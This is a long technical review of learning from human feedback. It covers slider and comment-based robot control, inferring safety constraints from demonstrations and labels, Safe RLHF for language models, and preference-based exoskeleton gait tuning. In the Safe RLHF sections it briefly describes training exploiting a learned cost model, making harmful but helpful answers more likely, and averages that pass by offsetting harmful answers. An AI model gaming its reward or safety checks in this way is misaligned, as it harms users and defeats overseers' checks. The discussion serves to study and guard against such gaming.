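*Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) presents ACORD, a method that lets people adjust attributes while the robot is working. A robot arm traces a shape with a paintbrush, and the user has one slider for the brush's height, which changes the width of the line, and another for the brush's angle.

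During training, the program moves the sliders at random, and a second network predicts each slider's position from the brush's height or angle. The robot's reward is −log of the difference between the prediction and the true position. If a slider is at 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 gives a reward of 2.3 and a prediction of 0.3 gives 0.7. The robot therefore learns to behave in ways that reveal each slider's position. It gets a penalty instead whenever it stops making progress along the shape. Nobody has to label clips, because the robot can measure height and angle directly.

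The researchers recruited 24 people and analysed results from 23. Each person painted a house and a heart in three ways: with the sliders, by choosing one of six fixed styles beforehand, and by steering the brush's height and angle with a controller while software assisted. With the sliders, 82% felt in control, compared with 73% with the controller and 30% with the fixed styles.

People found the fixed styles much less mentally demanding, but 83% preferred the sliders to them. The study found no clear preference between the sliders and the controller. After the researchers corrected for misaligned paintings, the fixed styles traced the shapes most consistently, followed by the sliders and then the controller.

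Low effort is therefore a poor predictor of what people want when they care about the style of the result. Someone judging hundreds of clips would probably care more about effort than someone painting two pictures.

### Comments that become reward code

The owner may want a change for which there is no slider. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, accept comments in ordinary language, such as "go slower, that's stressful to watch", and use language models to turn each comment into a reward function:

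1. Grounding: a model receives the comment, the earlier comments, and images and data from the robot's last attempt. It rewrites "no, get it to the center" as a full instruction to push the ball to the centre of the target, and keeps an earlier request to start further back.
2. Staging: the model plans a series of stages, each with a single outcome that the robot can earn reward for.
3. Coding: another model writes the reward function. The program runs the code to find errors, and a series of review questions produces alternative versions.
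4. Training: reinforcement learning trains a policy on up to three versions. The person watches videos of the resulting policies, chooses one and can comment again.

Annotators hired online gave 116 comments in 35 sequences about simulated robot arms. The language models were GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, and newer models would probably write better code.

| Tasks | Comments | Success rate | Annotator more satisfied | Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) |
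| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 80 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 76.4 |
| Long | 36 | 82.2% | 88.8% | 92.4 |
| All | 116 | 87% | 86% | 79.0 |

The two percentages in the bottom row measure different things. Success means the policy met the condition written in the generated code, while satisfaction means the annotator was happier with the new behaviour than with the previous one. The success rate was higher for the short tasks, but satisfaction was higher for the long ones.

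A policy can succeed at a task without satisfying the annotator. When a comment had unusual phrasing, the system sometimes ignored most of it and returned almost the same reward function as before, so the robot reliably did the old task. An annotator can also prefer a policy that fails. One annotator wanted the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway, and the annotator preferred one with a success rate of zero, which pushed the ball gently but never got it there. This person cared more about the pushing than the final position, but the comment did not make this clear.

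The success figure describes the most successful policy for each comment, and the annotators chose that policy only 66% of the time. So the 87% and the 86% often describe different policies. A developer needs both measures, satisfaction to notice ignored comments and the success rate to know whether the robot can reliably do what the code rewarded.

Srivastava and colleagues report 33% higher satisfaction than two earlier systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, which also write reward code. They gave each system one attempt per comment, although the earlier ones were designed to refine a fixed goal over several rounds. When comments only corrected how the robot performed the same task, the earlier systems did about as well.

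Comments that refer to past events are unsuitable for this kind of reward. The reward code had almost no access to earlier states, so the researchers asked annotators to avoid such comments. When someone asked the robot to pause 2 centimetres above a ball and then continue down, the most successful policies paused there and never continued. The cloth example had the same limitation, because the reward needed a record of the last cloth used. Mistakes can also carry over between comments. In one sequence, the new code inherited a target 10 centimetres too high, and the robot repeatedly failed to pick up an apple.

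*ROSETTA* is one of a growing number of such methods. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, says that feedback used in this way must compile, run and reflect what the person meant. The last condition is the hardest to check. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a walking robot and correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and body height. But it combined them in a way that penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, and the resulting reward favoured not walking at all. The researchers deliberately did not revise the code after training. An annotator watching the robot would have noticed the problem at once.

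Other methods learn a reward from comments without writing code. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), the user comments on a single trajectory. If she says "slower", the program infers that she prefers a slower version both to the one she saw and to versions changed in ways she did not ask for, such as a higher one. Urcelay and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Rewards*, report that a language model can translate written feedback into labels for individual states, and that people then need fewer interactions than with other methods.

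### What each form asks of the evaluator

| Form | What she must perceive | What she must name | Evidence on effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Which of two clips is better | Nothing | 8.7 a minute |
| Rating | How good a clip is, by a steady standard | Nothing | 14 a minute, with two classes |
| Attribute | Whether a quality is too strong or too weak | An attribute the builders have taught | About 3 to 4 answers per target, in simulation |
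| Slider | How the behaviour changes as she moves it | Nothing, but the slider must exist | More mentally demanding than choosing a fixed style |
| Comment | What is wrong or missing | The change she wants, in her own words | One comment per round of training, with no times reported |

Counting answers alone exaggerates the differences. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, the 85 to 162 comparisons in Guan and colleagues' tests would take a person about 10 to 19 minutes, so attributes can't save each user more than that. The builders could spend much longer. Fully sorting 200 clips by pairwise comparison takes about 1,250 comparisons, so sorting them for two attributes would take nearly five hours. Attributes would then save human time overall only after roughly 15 to 30 users. Sorting the clips only partially would lower the number of users needed, and builders who can compute the attribute from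 sensor data don't need to sort clips.

The forms of feedback differ more when the owner cannot name the quality she wants. Suppose she dislikes some wipes because they seem hesitant, but cannot find that word. She can still compare or rate them, because a reward model needs only her reactions. But if the hesitant wipes were also slow, the model could learn that she dislikes slowness. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) lets people add a written reason to each comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions", but this owner cannot put her reason into words.

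With comments, she can describe her reaction and leave the language model to infer the cause. The reward code can use only what the robot or simulator measures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, notes that if the available variables miss something important, precise code can still reward the wrong behaviour.

Sliders and attributes don't let users ask for a quality that the designers did not include. Sheidlower and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes designers know what users care about, and suggest working with users to find out. Guan and colleagues tried to discover attributes automatically with a neural network, which grouped clips that looked alike but did not arrange them in any meaningful order.

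Their method can also identify an attribute by its position in a list instead of by name, so "attribute 3" works as well as "hesitancy". But it needs a person who can order clips by that attribute. Guan and colleagues mention that a user who wants a new concept could supply these orderings herself, though their experiments did not test whether real users can do so consistently.

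## Learning the limits from human labels

The constraints on the game characters and walking robots all relied on code that could detect the unwanted event. The owner of a kitchen robot may not be able to provide such code. She knows at once when the robot has carried a hot pan too close to her child, but "too close" depends on the pan, the child's age and which way the child is facing. A program can instead infer the constraint from the behavior of careful people or from recordings that people have marked as safe or unsafe.

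### Inferring a limit from a detour

If a skilled person passes up a route that looks better, a hidden constraint may explain the choice. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a program that looks for trajectories that would have served the demonstrator's objective better than the safe ones she chose, and treats them as unsafe.

Suppose the kitchen floor is a three-by-three grid. The owner walks from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column. Each move takes her one column to the right, either straight or diagonally, so she has three routes. The route through the centre has length 2, and the routes through the cells above and below it each have length 2.83.

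*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that people tend to take good routes but not always the best one. The probability that a person takes a route is proportional to exp(reward), where the reward here is minus the route's length.

| Route | exp(−length) | Probability with no constraint | Probability if the centre is forbidden |
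| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | 0.135 | 53% | 0% |
| Above | 0.059 | 23% | 50% |
| Below | 0.059 | 23% | 50% |

The owner crosses ten times, five times above the centre and five times below. With no constraint, the chance that all ten crossings miss the centre is about 1 in 2,000. Her behaviour is about 2,000 times as likely if the centre is banned, so the program infers a ban.

On larger problems, Scobee and Sastry's method builds up the constraints one at a time:

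1. Start with a known reward and no constraints.
2. List the candidate constraints, each of which forbids one cell, one action or one feature of the environment. Discard any that a demonstration violates.
3. Calculate what share of the expected routes each candidate would rule out, and add the one that rules out the most.
4. Repeat until a new constraint barely improves the match between the predicted routes and the demonstrated ones.

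The last step is necessary because forbidding everything that nobody did always fits the demonstrations best. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by KL divergence and stop when a new constraint reduces it by 0.1 or less. This threshold does not protect against small samples. If the owner had crossed only once, above the centre, a ban on the centre would reduce the divergence by 0.76, and a further ban on the cell below would reduce it by 0.69. Both reductions exceed 0.1, so the program would forbid both cells after a single walk. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the method also inferred more false constraints when it had fewer demonstrations.

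They then learned 16 volunteers' ordinary preference for short routes from walks without an obstacle, and recorded the same volunteers walking around one on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and forbade three that were clear. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on moving up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal had a reason to move that way. The method also cannot learn a ban that is broken even once in the recorded walks, so if the owner crosses the centre once in a hundred walks, it cannot forbid the centre.

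*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on this method and gave the field its name. Later methods often alternate between two steps, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes. The first trains a classifier to separate the states the current policy visits from those the expert visits. The second retrains the policy to earn as much reward as it can under the constraint the classifier has learned. If the policy keeps cutting through the centre and the expert never does, the classifier marks the centre as forbidden and the policy has to find another route. The retraining takes a lot of computation, as *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) acknowledges.

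### Forbidden or merely unattractive

The owner may avoid the centre because a glass panel in the floor would break under the robot, or because she finds a thick rug there unpleasant to walk on. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward does not.

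Much depends on that assumption. If crossing the rug carries a penalty of 3, the owner crosses it on about 5% of her walks, and the chance of seeing no crossing in ten walks is 57%. Ten walks are therefore too few to distinguish the rug from the glass. A hundred would probably be enough, but if the penalty is 10, she crosses only about once in 19,000 walks.

The difference matters when circumstances change. If chairs block both detours, a robot that has learned a penalty crosses the centre, while one that has learned a ban stays where it is. Crossing is right if the robot was avoiding a rug, but staying is right if it was avoiding glass. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point formally. Under its assumptions, a constrained task is equivalent to an unconstrained one with suitable penalties, but the penalised reward may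 not carry over to an environment that works differently or has other limits.

Demonstrations with different purposes help separate the two explanations. If the owner still takes the detour when she is in a great hurry, a small penalty no longer explains it. But this inference requires knowing how much the hurry mattered to her, and usually nobody can say.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer the limits without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. They assume that every demonstration is safe and that the hidden limits apply to averages of known features, or to weighted sums of those averages. For example, the features could be the minutes per evening that the stove is on and the number of times the robot passes close to the cat.

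| Demonstration | Stove (minutes) | Close passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

Alternating between A and B averages 20 minutes and 4 passes. Both A and B meet every limit of this kind, so the mixture does too, whatever the limits are. The same holds for every mixture of the three, so the triangle between them is safe. An evening with 30 minutes and 6 passes lies outside the triangle. Each value occurred in some safe demonstration, but a hidden limit might rule out the combination. The robot can maximise any new reward inside the triangle, and Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

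They also prove that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, can't give this guarantee. The best policy under a limit may have to randomise, as in the 30% example, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic best policy, which may break the limit.

In a driving simulation, the researchers learned the limits from left and right turns at a junction, then applied them to a car going straight on. Their method's policies stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances. However, the demonstrations were synthetic, and the car stood still before the junction when the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set.

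This method resolves the ambiguity by treating everything outside the demonstrated range as forbidden. The rule is sensible around hot oil or glass floors, but it works poorly for a robot whose owner has never demonstrated a busy evening, because the robot will treat anything that only a busy evening requires as forbidden.

### Marking recordings as safe or unsafe

Good demonstrations are hard to get when the robot's body differs from the person's. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask the evaluator to judge the robot's own behaviour instead. She watches a trajectory, the program divides it into segments, and she marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The reward and the threshold are known, and the program has to learn which steps are unsafe.

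Her label does not say which step was to blame. The obvious approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these for the whole segment. But if a segment has 500 steps and each looks 99% safe, the product is only 0.7%, and with numbers this small the training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues give each step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the separate steps. A step then counts as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones:

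| Step | Times in safe segments | Times in unsafe segments | Learned label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging a knife | 0 | 20 | Unsafe |
| Wiping the counter | 60 | 20 | Safe |
| Opening the knife drawer | 5 | 20 | Unsafe |

The last label is wrong. Opening the drawer is harmless, but it was marked unsafe because the robot mostly did it before swinging a knife. More data or shorter segments make such mistakes rarer. With accurate labels and enough data, the only mistakes left are safe steps marked unsafe, because a truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment. The learned cost is then never lower than the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets the real one. However, this makes the robot too cautious. Raising the threshold by hand improved its performance in one test, but the designer then has another number to tune and may lose the guarantee.

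To save labels, the program shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, this produced about 1,950 queries and worked better than other ways of choosing 2,000 queries. At the 14 ratings a minute that White and colleagues measured for short clips, 1,950 labels would take over two hours.

On seven of eleven benchmark tasks, the method earned at least about 80% of the reward of an algorithm that knew the true cost. Seven tasks used one label per episode, but the other four and three driving scenarios needed a label for every step. In the driving scenarios, the untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe, and the program would have learned nothing. A script generated all the labels from the true cost function, so the experiments did not test how people handle the labeling.

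A learned cost can also be reused. Chirra and colleagues learned one while training a simple wheeled-style agent called Point, then used it to train a very different agent, Doggo, without new labels. On a task with a boundary, Doggo broke the limit on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained with the true cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward. Inferring a limit doesn't reduce the initial labeling, but the evaluator may not have to repeat it for the next robot.

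*SafeMIL* (2025) has the same difficulty assigning blame, because a short piece of a bad trajectory may contain nothing bad. It therefore compares groups of pieces, since a large enough group from bad trajectories should have a higher average cost than a group from unlabelled ones.

### Separate labels for help and harm

In language models, the unacceptable behaviour is a harmful answer, which people again recognise more easily than they can define. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first large application of learned limits to these models. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator choosing between them must decide privately how much helpfulness and harmlessness each count.

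Dai and colleagues paid workers to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

The safety labels give the cost model a fixed zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack, so its scores can separate acceptable answers from bad answers that merely beat worse ones. Each label counts as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. An answer with a cost of 2 has a predicted 88% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −1 has a 27% chance.

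The researchers wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since this is hard to enforce, they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The designer sets d, and a larger value demands a safer model. A Lagrange multiplier then adjusts the weight on the cost during training.

The researchers applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, collecting new labels each time. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The researchers also tried seven fixed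 weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none combined helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

The model is old now, but many later methods build on its design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to questions about images and reports improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. Other work tries to reduce the computation needed for training, because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, Safe RLHF has to train three models. *BSO* (2026) describes two variants of direct preference optimisation, SACPO and SafeDPO. SACPO trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. SafeDPO changes the data by reversing any pair in which the workers preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Safety has strict priority in those pairs, so nobody has to choose how much helpfulness a given risk is worth. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment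 via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that work without fitted reward models and proves that they converge. Such methods may run slightly altered policies just to collect feedback on them, so *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training, including the altered ones, to meet the limits on harm.

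### Whether separate questions are easier

Dai and colleagues' workers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, which is the best evidence that splitting the question helps. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% of overall preferences. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less.

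These are real gains, but agreement among workers doesn't show that the task was easier. The researchers report no times or ratings of effort, and each worker had to give two rankings and a safety label instead of one preference. The split also shifts the hard decision of how to weigh help against harm from the workers to the designer, who makes it by choosing d and the 14 categories.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that Safe RLHF and inverse constrained reinforcement learning both require someone to separate the task from the safety requirement beforehand, whereas real preferences often mix several unknown objectives. For example, a robot's owner may dislike how fast it wipes without knowing whether the speed seems dangerous, noisy or careless.

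### Errors in the learned cost

The cost model's scores are learned from human judgements, so they can be wrong. In the final round of Safe RLHF, the model correctly classified 85.88% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

Some errors make the cost model too strict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that when two harmless answers are compared, the cost model must still give one of them a higher cost. It shows two harmless examples, one about a jailbreak scene in a book, that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe (0.80 and 0.70) and the paper's own classifier scored as safe (0.05 and 0.35). The mechanism is plausible, but two examples chosen by a competitor don't show how common the problem is.

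Underestimating cost is more dangerous than overestimating it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that cost models based on Bradley–Terry underestimate the cost of rare disasters. Suppose a robot breaks nothing on nine evenings and 20 items on the tenth. The average is 2, which exceeds a limit of 1. A cost model can rank the tenth evening as the worst and label it unsafe, yet give it a cost of only 3. The predicted average is then 0.3, so the robot appears to be within the limit. Li and colleagues push the predicted cost of every unsafe trajectory above a margin instead of just above zero. This raises the estimate, but someone has to choose the margin, and the labels still don't record that 20 items broke.

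A limit on the average cost leaves another loophole, even when the costs are right. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −0.3, and the model passes because the very harmless answers offset the harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation and counts every negative cost as zero, which raises the average in the example to 0.6, so the model fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the 2025 paper's remedy as a probabilistic guarantee with high confidence. Such a guarantee applies to the learned cost, so it is only as reliable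 as the labels and the model fitted to them.

Training can exploit the cost model, as it can a reward model. The constraint doesn't penalize a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe, and if that answer is also helpful, training makes it more likely. An error rate of one in seven on a fixed test set can therefore understate the problem. Dai and colleagues' repeated labelling and deliberate attacks are the right response. Their final figure of 2.45% is based on human judgments rather than the cost model's scores.

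## Preference search within set ranges: exoskeleton walking

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn around the hips and legs. The company Wandercraft designed one, called Atalante, to let people with complete paraplegia walk again. It has 12 motorised joints and needs no crutches. In 2019 and 2020, a group based at the California Institute of Technology used it in three experiments on finding comfortable gaits. Engineers computed a library of stable gaits and chose the range for each setting. Wearers compared how the gaits felt in all three experiments. In the last one, they also gave ordinal labels (ratings in ordered categories), from which a program learned which gaits to avoid.

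### Why comfort has no agreed score

Researchers usually judge exoskeletons by metabolic cost, the energy a person uses while walking. This measure makes little sense for Atalante, which moves the wearer's legs without their effort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) measured metabolic cost anyway and found that they could not tell from it which gaits people preferred.

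Metabolic cost matters more for lighter devices that assist people who can walk, but it still leaves out much of what they care about. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 11 healthy people tune the timing of a hip exoskeleton. The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, but shifting a person's preferred timings by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change the energy saving. They add that even if every relevant factor could be measured, nobody would know how to weight them. This is also a problem for a designer choosing reward weights.

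Physical measures of stability do no better. A statically stable gait always keeps the centre of mass above the supporting feet, while a more dynamic gait lets it move beyond them for part of the step. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) checked two such measures against people's choices. The measure that favours dynamic gaits predicted all of one subject's choices but only 12.5% of another's. The measure that favours static gaits predicted 50% of the first subject's choices and all of the second's. Any single score based on these measures would therefore suit one of these two people badly.

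Researchers can also ask users for a numerical rating. *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* describes an experiment in which 14 healthy people walked for three minutes with each setting of an ankle exoskeleton and then rated their comfort on a tablet. The Caltech group used comparisons instead because studies in other fields had found them more reliable than numerical scores.

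Each judgement takes a long time because the wearer has to walk before answering. In the 2020 experiment by Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, setup took an hour and the 36 trials took another hour, or about 100 seconds each. At the rate that White and colleagues measured for video clips, an evaluator could make 14 comparisons in 100 seconds. Wearers also get tired, have to experience the bad gaits as well as the good ones, and have difficulty remembering more than two trials at once.

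### Estimating the utility of untried gaits

With so few judgements, the program has to estimate how people would feel about gaits they have never tried. It assumes that every gait x has an unknown utility f(x) for the wearer, and that similar gaits have similar utilities. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption through a formula for the correlation between two gaits:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

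The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. If ℓ is 3 centimetres, the utilities of two step lengths that differ by 1 centimetre have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation falls to 0.61 at a difference of 3 centimetres and 0.14 at 6.

A second formula connects the utilities to the wearer's answers:

P(A over B) = g((f(A) − f(B)) / c)

Here g is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and c is larger for less reliable answers. If g is logistic, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to utilities divided by c. After each answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to utility functions that make the answer likely. It approximates the result with bell curves, which give each gait an estimated utility and a standard deviation.

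Suppose a wearer tries steps of 10 and 14 centimetres and prefers 14. With ℓ at 3 centimetres, this preference also changes the estimates for all other step lengths. The table sets the new estimate for 14 centimetres to 1.

| Step length (cm) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated utility | −1.13 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.65 |

The estimate is highest near 15 centimetres, which the wearer has not tried, because that length is closer to the preferred gait than to the rejected one. The estimate may be wrong, but a trial at 15 centimetres would help correct it.

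### Searching for the preferred gait

The 2019 method, CoSpar, uses this model to look for the gait a person likes best. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a utility function at random from those that could explain the answers so far, with likelier functions drawn more often.
2. Let the wearer walk with the gait that this function rates highest.
3. Ask whether it was better or worse than the previous gait. The wearer may have no preference.
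4. Invite a suggestion, such as a slightly longer step. The program counts this as a preference for the suggested gait over the current one, with less weight than a real comparison if the researchers choose.
5. Update the estimates.

The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, balances trying new gaits against repeating good ones. While the program's estimates are uncertain, the draws differ widely and so do the gaits. As answers accumulate, most draws lead to the same few gaits.

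Tucker and colleagues tested CoSpar on three able-bodied people, who each walked with 20 gaits. CoSpar could choose from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, spaced according to how well people can tell neighbouring lengths apart. Each person then walked with the three gaits that had the highest, average and lowest utility in the model, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance once in 216 attempts.

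This is good evidence that the model learned something, but the problem was small enough that a person could have tried all 15 step lengths within the 20 trials. One of the three people also tested two settings at a time, first step length with step duration (150 gaits) and then step length with step width (90 gaits). The blind rankings matched the model again.

CoSpar becomes too slow with more settings because it updates the estimate for every gait after every answer. Six settings with ten levels each give a million gaits, and the program would need to store a correlation for each pair of them. In each trial, the 2020 method, LineCoSpar, instead draws a line through the search space in a random direction from the gait with the highest estimate, and updates only the gaits on that line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested. If the line has 20 points, the program handles at most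 78 gaits in the thirtieth trial, however many settings there are.

The program chooses a single point on this line, and the wearer compares the resulting gait with the previous one. It works this way because an exoskeleton wearer can't look along the line and stop at the best point, as users of Koyama and colleagues' slider could.

Tucker and colleagues tested LineCoSpar on six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton. Each person completed 30 trials over six settings. They then compared the gait the model rated highest with four random gaits, without knowing that this test had begun. Four people preferred the model's gait all four times, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once.

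That makes 20 of 24 choices, which would happen by chance about once in 1,300 attempts. However, random gaits are easy to beat. A gait that wins 83% of such comparisons could still be worse than a sixth of the search space, or well over 100,000 gaits out of a million. Noise in the answers probably makes the true share smaller. The test shows that the search usually found a good gait, but not that it found the best one.

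Suggestions sped up the search in simulation, but every simulated suggestion was a real improvement. In *POLAR*, which combines the group's methods in one software package, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds faster gaits uncomfortable. They recommend treating suggestions as less reliable than comparisons, and ordinal labels as less reliable still.

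### Learning which gaits to avoid

CoSpar and LineCoSpar concentrate on gaits that the wearer seems to like, so they learn little about other gaits. An engineer who wants to know why people prefer some gaits, or which settings matter, needs estimates across the whole search space. But a program that explores all of it will make wearers try many gaits they strongly dislike.

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, address this with ordinal labels. After each trial, the wearer gives the gait one of four labels:

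- Very bad: the wearer feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.
- Bad: the wearer dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- Neutral: the wearer neither likes nor dislikes the gait and would try it again.
- Good: the wearer likes the gait and would walk with it for a long time.

The very bad gaits form the region of avoidance, and the rest form the region of interest. ROIAL is designed to learn the utilities accurately in the region of interest while staying out of the region of avoidance.

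The model places three thresholds on the utility scale, b₁, b₂ and b₃, which separate the four labels. The probability of a label is the probability that the gait's noisy utility falls below the label's upper threshold minus the probability that it falls below the lower one. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and the noise level c is 0.5. A gait with a utility of 1.4 then has a 6% chance of being labelled very bad, 25% bad, 46% neutral and 23% good. The researchers fixed the thresholds and noise levels beforehand instead of estimating them for each person.

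For each trial, ROIAL picks 500 gaits at random and keeps those that satisfy

estimated utility + λ × standard deviation > b₁

The confidence parameter λ decides what happens to gaits the program is unsure about. A positive value gives them the benefit of the doubt, while a negative value excludes them until there is good evidence that they are acceptable. With b₁ at 0, four gaits might come out as follows:

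| Estimated utility | Standard deviation | λ = 0.45 | λ = −0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | Keep | Exclude |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | Keep | Exclude |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | Exclude | Exclude |

In simulation, lower values of λ led to fewer very bad gaits. With λ at −0.45, the program predicted preferences in the region of interest about as well as a program with no restriction, and it predicted labels slightly better. But the researchers report a λ of +0.45 for the experiment with people. If that sign is correct, the wearers had less protection from uncertain gaits than the simulated users did.

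With either value, a person may still experience a very bad gait, because the program starts without any labels and has to cross the boundary to find it. Li and colleagues accept this because an occasional uncomfortable gait is tolerable. The rule would not be acceptable for a limit that a robot must never break, such as keeping hot oil away from a child, so the designer has to set that kind of limit beforehand.

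### How much an answer can tell

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, while one label chosen from four carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A fifth category would raise this to 2.3 bits, but Li and colleagues expected more categories to tire people and make their labels less reliable.

Both maximums require that every answer be equally likely and that the wearer never answer at random. ROIAL allows for unreliable answers when it chooses the next gait. It picks the gait for which the uncertainty about the wearer's answer most exceeds the uncertainty that would remain if the wearer's utilities were known.

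Suppose two gaits feel almost the same. The wearer would be guessing which is better, so the answer carries no information, even though the program can't predict it. For another pair, the wearer may have a clear preference that the program can't yet predict. If either gait is equally likely to be the preferred one and the wearer answers according to their preference 95% of the time, the answer carries 0.71 bits. The program therefore favours questions that are informative and easy for the wearer to answer.

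The wearers labelled 30 gaits during training and could make up to 29 comparisons, so their feedback could carry at most 89 bits of information, 60 from the labels and 29 from the comparisons. The actual amount was lower, partly because a comparison adds almost no information when the two gaits already have different labels.

Picking one gait out of 1,750 takes about 11 bits, so 89 bits would be plenty. But labelling all 1,750 would take up to 3,500 bits if their labels were unrelated, so ROIAL can attempt to map the whole search space only because it assumes that similar gaits feel similar.

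### The ROIAL experiment

Three non-disabled people took part, two of whom had used an exoskeleton before. Li and colleagues divided step length into 10 levels, step duration into 7, and the maximum sideways and forward tilt of the pelvis (roll and pitch) into 5 each, which gives 1,750 gaits. They chose step length, step duration and pelvis roll because earlier users had often asked to change them.

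Each person walked with 30 training gaits, or 1.7% of the total, and then with 10 new gaits to test the predictions. They did not know when the test began. The test included at least two gaits the model predicted to be bad, two neutral and two good, with the rest picked at random. The researchers left out any gait predicted to be very bad, to spare the wearers.

Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the label the person gave. That is encouraging after so few trials, but the standard is lenient. A prediction of "neutral" meets it unless the person's label was "very bad". If the model had guessed bad, neutral and good equally often, and people had used all four labels equally often regardless of the guess, two-thirds of the predictions would have met it. The test also can't show whether the program identified the region of avoidance correctly, since nobody walked with the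 gaits it had predicted to be very bad.

According to the estimated utilities, all three people strongly disliked gaits at the lowest values of pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Li and colleagues also measured how much each setting influenced the model's estimates for each person by scrambling the values of one setting at a time.

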